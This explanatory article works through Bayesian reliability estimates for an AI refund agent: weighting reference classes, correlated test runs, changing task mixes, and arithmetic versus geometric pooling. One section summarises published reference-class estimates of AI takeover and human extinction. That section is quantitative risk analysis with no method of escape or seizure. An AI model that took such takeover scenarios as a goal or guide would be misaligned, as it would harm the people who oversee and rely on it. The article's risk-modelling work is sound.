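| Class | Rate before the test | Rate after it | m | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 1% | 0.27% | 7.5% | 37% |
| Clerks | 0.1% | 0.15% | 12.5% | 63% |
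| Software | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The combined estimate is the weighted average of the updated rates, about 0.2%, down from 0.37% before the test. The 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.5%, so the test has ruled out the software rate, but the agent's rate is still uncertain.

Automation keeps 37% of the weight even though its original rate was five times too high, because Beta(1, 99) is a wide curve that also gives some probability to rates near 0.2%.

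The starting weights matter little here. A manager who begins with 98% on software and 1% on each of the others ends with an estimate of 0.19%, while one who begins with 98% on automation ends with 0.27%.

### When the test finds no failures

Now suppose the agent handles all 1,000 requests without a failure. For a Beta(1, b) prior, the probability of this result is b/(b + 1,000), and the same steps give:

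| Class | Rate after the test | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 1 in 1,100 | 5.7% |
| Clerks | 1 in 2,000 | 31.6% |
| Software | 1 in 101,000 | 62.7% |

The classes' estimates still differ by a factor of about 90. The combined estimate is about 1 in 4,600, and nearly all of it comes from the automation and clerk classes. The software class has most of the weight but contributes only 3% of the total because its rate is so low.

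The starting weights matter much more this time. The manager who began with 98% on software now estimates 1 in 76,000, and the one who began with 98% on automation estimates 1 in 1,200. With two failures, their estimates were less than a factor of two apart. The highest and lowest class estimates would come within a factor of two only after about 100,000 requests without a failure. For rare failures, the estimate still depends mainly on the choice of class, and the formula only makes that dependence visible.

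A prior meant to express no opinion can still be far from neutral about rare failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the usual formula for error bars gives a width of zero when a model gets every question right, which wrongly suggests certainty. The alternatives they recommend include starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every failure rate as equally plausible. That is sensible for a small test of ordinary accuracy, but after 1,000 successes and no failures it gives an average failure rate of 1 in 1,002, slightly more pessimistic than the automation class.

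### What can break the calculation

The calculation depends on four assumptions, each of which can easily fail: all 1,000 runs came from one system, the runs were independent, future requests will resemble them, and the list of classes is good enough.

After the two failures, the retailer might fix the agent and test it again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports a result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the earlier successes and failures, and assuming the fix changed nothing, is more conservative than discarding them. Suppose the retailer starts from Beta(1, 1) and wants an average failure rate of 0.1%. It needs 998 new runs without a failure if it discards the earlier results, and 1,998 if it keeps them. Neither method covers a fix that makes the agent worse, and a new underlying model needs the kind of side-by-side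 test described earlier.

If the 1,000 requests are 100 emails that the retailer sent ten times each, the agent will tend to get all ten copies of an email right or all ten wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between copies, the 1,000 runs provide only about as much evidence as 180 independent ones. If none failed, the automation estimate would be about 1 in 280 instead of 1 in 1,100. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even a slight correlation can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

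Ignoring correlation can have a large effect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared two ways of estimating a language model's error rates from its repeated judgments. On one benchmark, the method that treated repeats as independent gave intervals about twelve times narrower than the one that allowed for correlation. It also underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, compared with 26 for the other method.

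A reliability claim has to state its conditions, including the mix of tasks, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes this mix in its formal definition. The mix matters because failures cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), one small math model failed on about 0.15% of the problems built from one template and 12.5% of those built from another. Within a template, changing a person's name made little difference, but failures were concentrated in problems with a few particular numbers.

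Suppose the refund agent fails on 5% of requests that involve split payments and 0.1% of all others. If split payments rise from 1% of requests to 10%, the agent's overall failure rate goes from about 0.15% to 0.59%, although it hasn't changed.

The weights compare the classes only with one another, so if none of them fits, one can still get a high weight by being less wrong than the rest. If the agent had failed 50 times in 1,000 requests, the formula would have given automation practically all the weight. To guard against this, we can add a fourth class, "none of these", with the prior Beta(1, 1). With equal starting weights, it would get about 57% of the weight after those 50 failures, a clear sign that we should look for a better class. But this safeguard doesn't work when failures are rare. After 1,000 requests without a failure, "none of these" would have less than 0.1% of the weight,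 because its prior gave most of its probability to high failure rates.

We can report how much the estimate changes with the prior instead of choosing weights. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for teams of AI agents by updating 32 priors on the same test results and reporting the highest and lowest average rates. For the refund agent with two failures, our three priors would give a range of 0.003% to 0.27%. This range shows only how much the prior matters, so a complete report should also include the uncertainty from the small sample.

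### Classes that cover different failures

Each class could describe a different part of the agent's job, though so far we have assumed that one class has roughly the right rate for the whole job. Clerks are a reasonable class for misread emails, and payment software is a good one for duplicate or lost payments. If so, we should add the two rates, which gives 0.1% + 0.001% = 0.101%.

This sum is a lower bound, because it leaves out failures that neither class has, such as inventing a returns policy. We can't yet estimate from the test how much to add for those, because an agent with a true rate of 0.101% would have two or more failures in 1,000 requests about a quarter of the time.

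In *Multitudinous outside views*, the superforecaster David Manheim tries to forecast Tesla's stock price six months ahead. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but that range was useless because the stock was now at $1,800. The reference classes of all stocks, car makers' stocks and stocks that had risen ninefold in a year were no better. In the end he turned to option prices, which reflect what the market expects.

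Manheim concludes that a reference class always depends on a model of how the world works, and he recommends consulting several models. A commenter suggested that the real problem was how to weight the classes. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but that a useful causal model matters more. For example, once we model a stock price as a random walk, we need past cases to estimate how much prices vary, and the choice of cases matters less. The equivalent for the refund agent is to list the ways it can fail, then look for a class for each.

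### Two ways to average

When classes are rivals, we also have to choose how to average their estimates. The calculation above used the arithmetic mean, which adds the weighted probabilities. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. To compute it, we convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n estimates, and convert the result back to a probability.

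The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean barely matters for moderate probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The arithmetic mean is 50% and the geometric mean is 49%. But for the refund agent's original rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 0.37% and the geometric mean is 0.047%, about an eighth as much. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest number, whereas the geometric mean in effect averages orders of magnitude, so a very small number can lower it a lot.

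The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for cases where we think one model is roughly right but don't know which. For the refund agent, for example, if each class has a one in three chance of being right, a million requests will bring 10,000, 1,000 or 10 failures. The average of these is 3,670, which matches the arithmetic mean of the three failure rates. A retailer that used the geometric mean would plan for about 470.

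Arithmetic averaging also gives an outcome the same probability however we divide up the other outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain will be light or heavy. If we pool their forecasts for all three outcomes geometrically, the chance of no rain rises to 51.5%.

The case for the geometric mean is strongest when several people have seen partly different evidence about the same event. Someone who gives a very low probability may know something the others don't, and an arithmetic mean nearly ignores the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion. A commenter on the LessWrong post simulated experts who each check a changing probability at a random time. Those who check later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean. The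 commenter adds that it has also done better on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

The geometric mean also has a theoretical advantage. With fixed weights, it gives the same answer whether we pool the forecasts and then update on new evidence, or update each forecast and then pool. The arithmetic mean does this only if the weights change with the evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew give the rule for changing them, which is the same formula we used to weigh the three classes. The statistician Howard Raiffa proved it in 1968. Elkin and Pettigrew think the change makes sense because a forecaster who expected the evidence deserves more weight.

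One careless estimate can pull the arithmetic mean far too high or the geometric mean far too low. Another commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean is about one in 20 million. But a single estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are.

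The arithmetic mean seems right for the refund agent, because the classes give competing estimates of the same failure rate and the retailer's losses depend on the number of failures. The most pessimistic class will contribute most of the mean, so it is especially important to test how well that class fits the agent.

### An attempt at extinction

The choice of average can matter a great deal when the estimates span many orders of magnitude. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for what might happen if people build AI more capable than themselves. One class concerns the share of other species' resources that a newly capable species takes over. Its arithmetic mean is 5.99% and its geometric mean is 0.0141%, about 425 times lower.

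The members of this class range from 50%, the share of land that people use, down to less than one in ten billion. Many of the small numbers come from counting other primates as well as humans. Humans have taken over a great deal, but the other great apes and primates have not, so Freitas-Groff also divides the human figures by 8, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species. The combined estimate depends heavily on how the members are averaged. The arithmetic mean of just the largest and smallest is 25%, but their geometric mean is about 0.0009%.

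The same decision affects the estimates of extinction. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived. Dividing by 8 turns this into 6.25%, and dividing by 450 turns it into 0.11%. For human extinction within fifty years, the classes give:

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other species, after a more capable one appears | 6.69% | 0.524% |
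| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The figures for earlier inventions depend heavily on the prior, since no invention has yet caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives an average of 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless inventions. For the same history, counting 7 broad categories of invention gives about 6%, while counting 80 separate inventions gives about 0.6%. These are close to the ends of the range Freitas-Groff reports for this class.

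Freitas-Groff puts the prior for extinction from AI by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with a mean of about 0.03% to 4%. The range for the mean comes largely from the choice of average. Across the fifty-year classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the geometric mean is 0.032%. Freitas-Groff calls the 2023 work rough, says that he set some of the weights by intuition, and asks readers to adjust the results in light of other arguments.

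No method of averaging could overcome Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that such classes don't share a mechanism with extinction from AI. Freitas-Groff himself says that product defects are probably quite different from an AI with the wrong goals. But because he lists every class and weight, a critic can remove the classes that fit badly and recalculate the estimate. The result is very low using only the asteroid-like threats and much higher using only the comparison with other species.

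### What a written estimate should state

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate catastrophic risks from AI, such as its use in cyberattacks. The participants largely agreed that the field needs several models rather than one. Kahneman said that disagreement between reference classes is a reason to look closer, and the same applies to models, where differences between results can show which assumption matters most. Models can also give different estimates of a risk but support the same decision. The retailer's managers might have estimates that differ a hundredfold for how often the agent will pay a fraudster a very large sum, and still agree that a spending limit would help more than a second reviewer.

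Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the assumptions behind each number, along with the evidence for them, so that people can tell when one has stopped being true. Participants generally thought that new evidence should trigger an update, rather than the calendar alone. For the refund agent, a written estimate could look like this:

- **Claim.** In the next quarter, the agent will fail on about 0.2% of requests, with a 95% interval of 0.04% to 0.5%. A failure is a wrong amount, a wrong recipient or a broken rule. The claim covers the current model with a $500 limit and no clerk approving each refund.
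- **Classes.** Automation, Beta(1, 99); clerks, Beta(1, 999); mature software, Beta(1, 99999). We treated them as rivals and averaged them arithmetically. None of them covers invented policies.
- **Weights.** Equal before the test, and 37%, 63% and 0.05% after it. Starting with 98% on software or on automation would give 0.19% or 0.27%.
- **Data.** Two failures in 1,000 different requests, drawn at random from last month's mail and checked by a person. The test included no deliberate fraud.
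- **What would change it.** A new model, a higher spending limit, a shift in the mix of requests, or seven or more failures in the next 1,000. If the estimate is sound, that many failures has only about a 3% chance of happening.

The retailer should write a separate estimate for very large payments to fraudsters, and note beside it that the estimate depends almost entirely on the reference classes and their starting weights.
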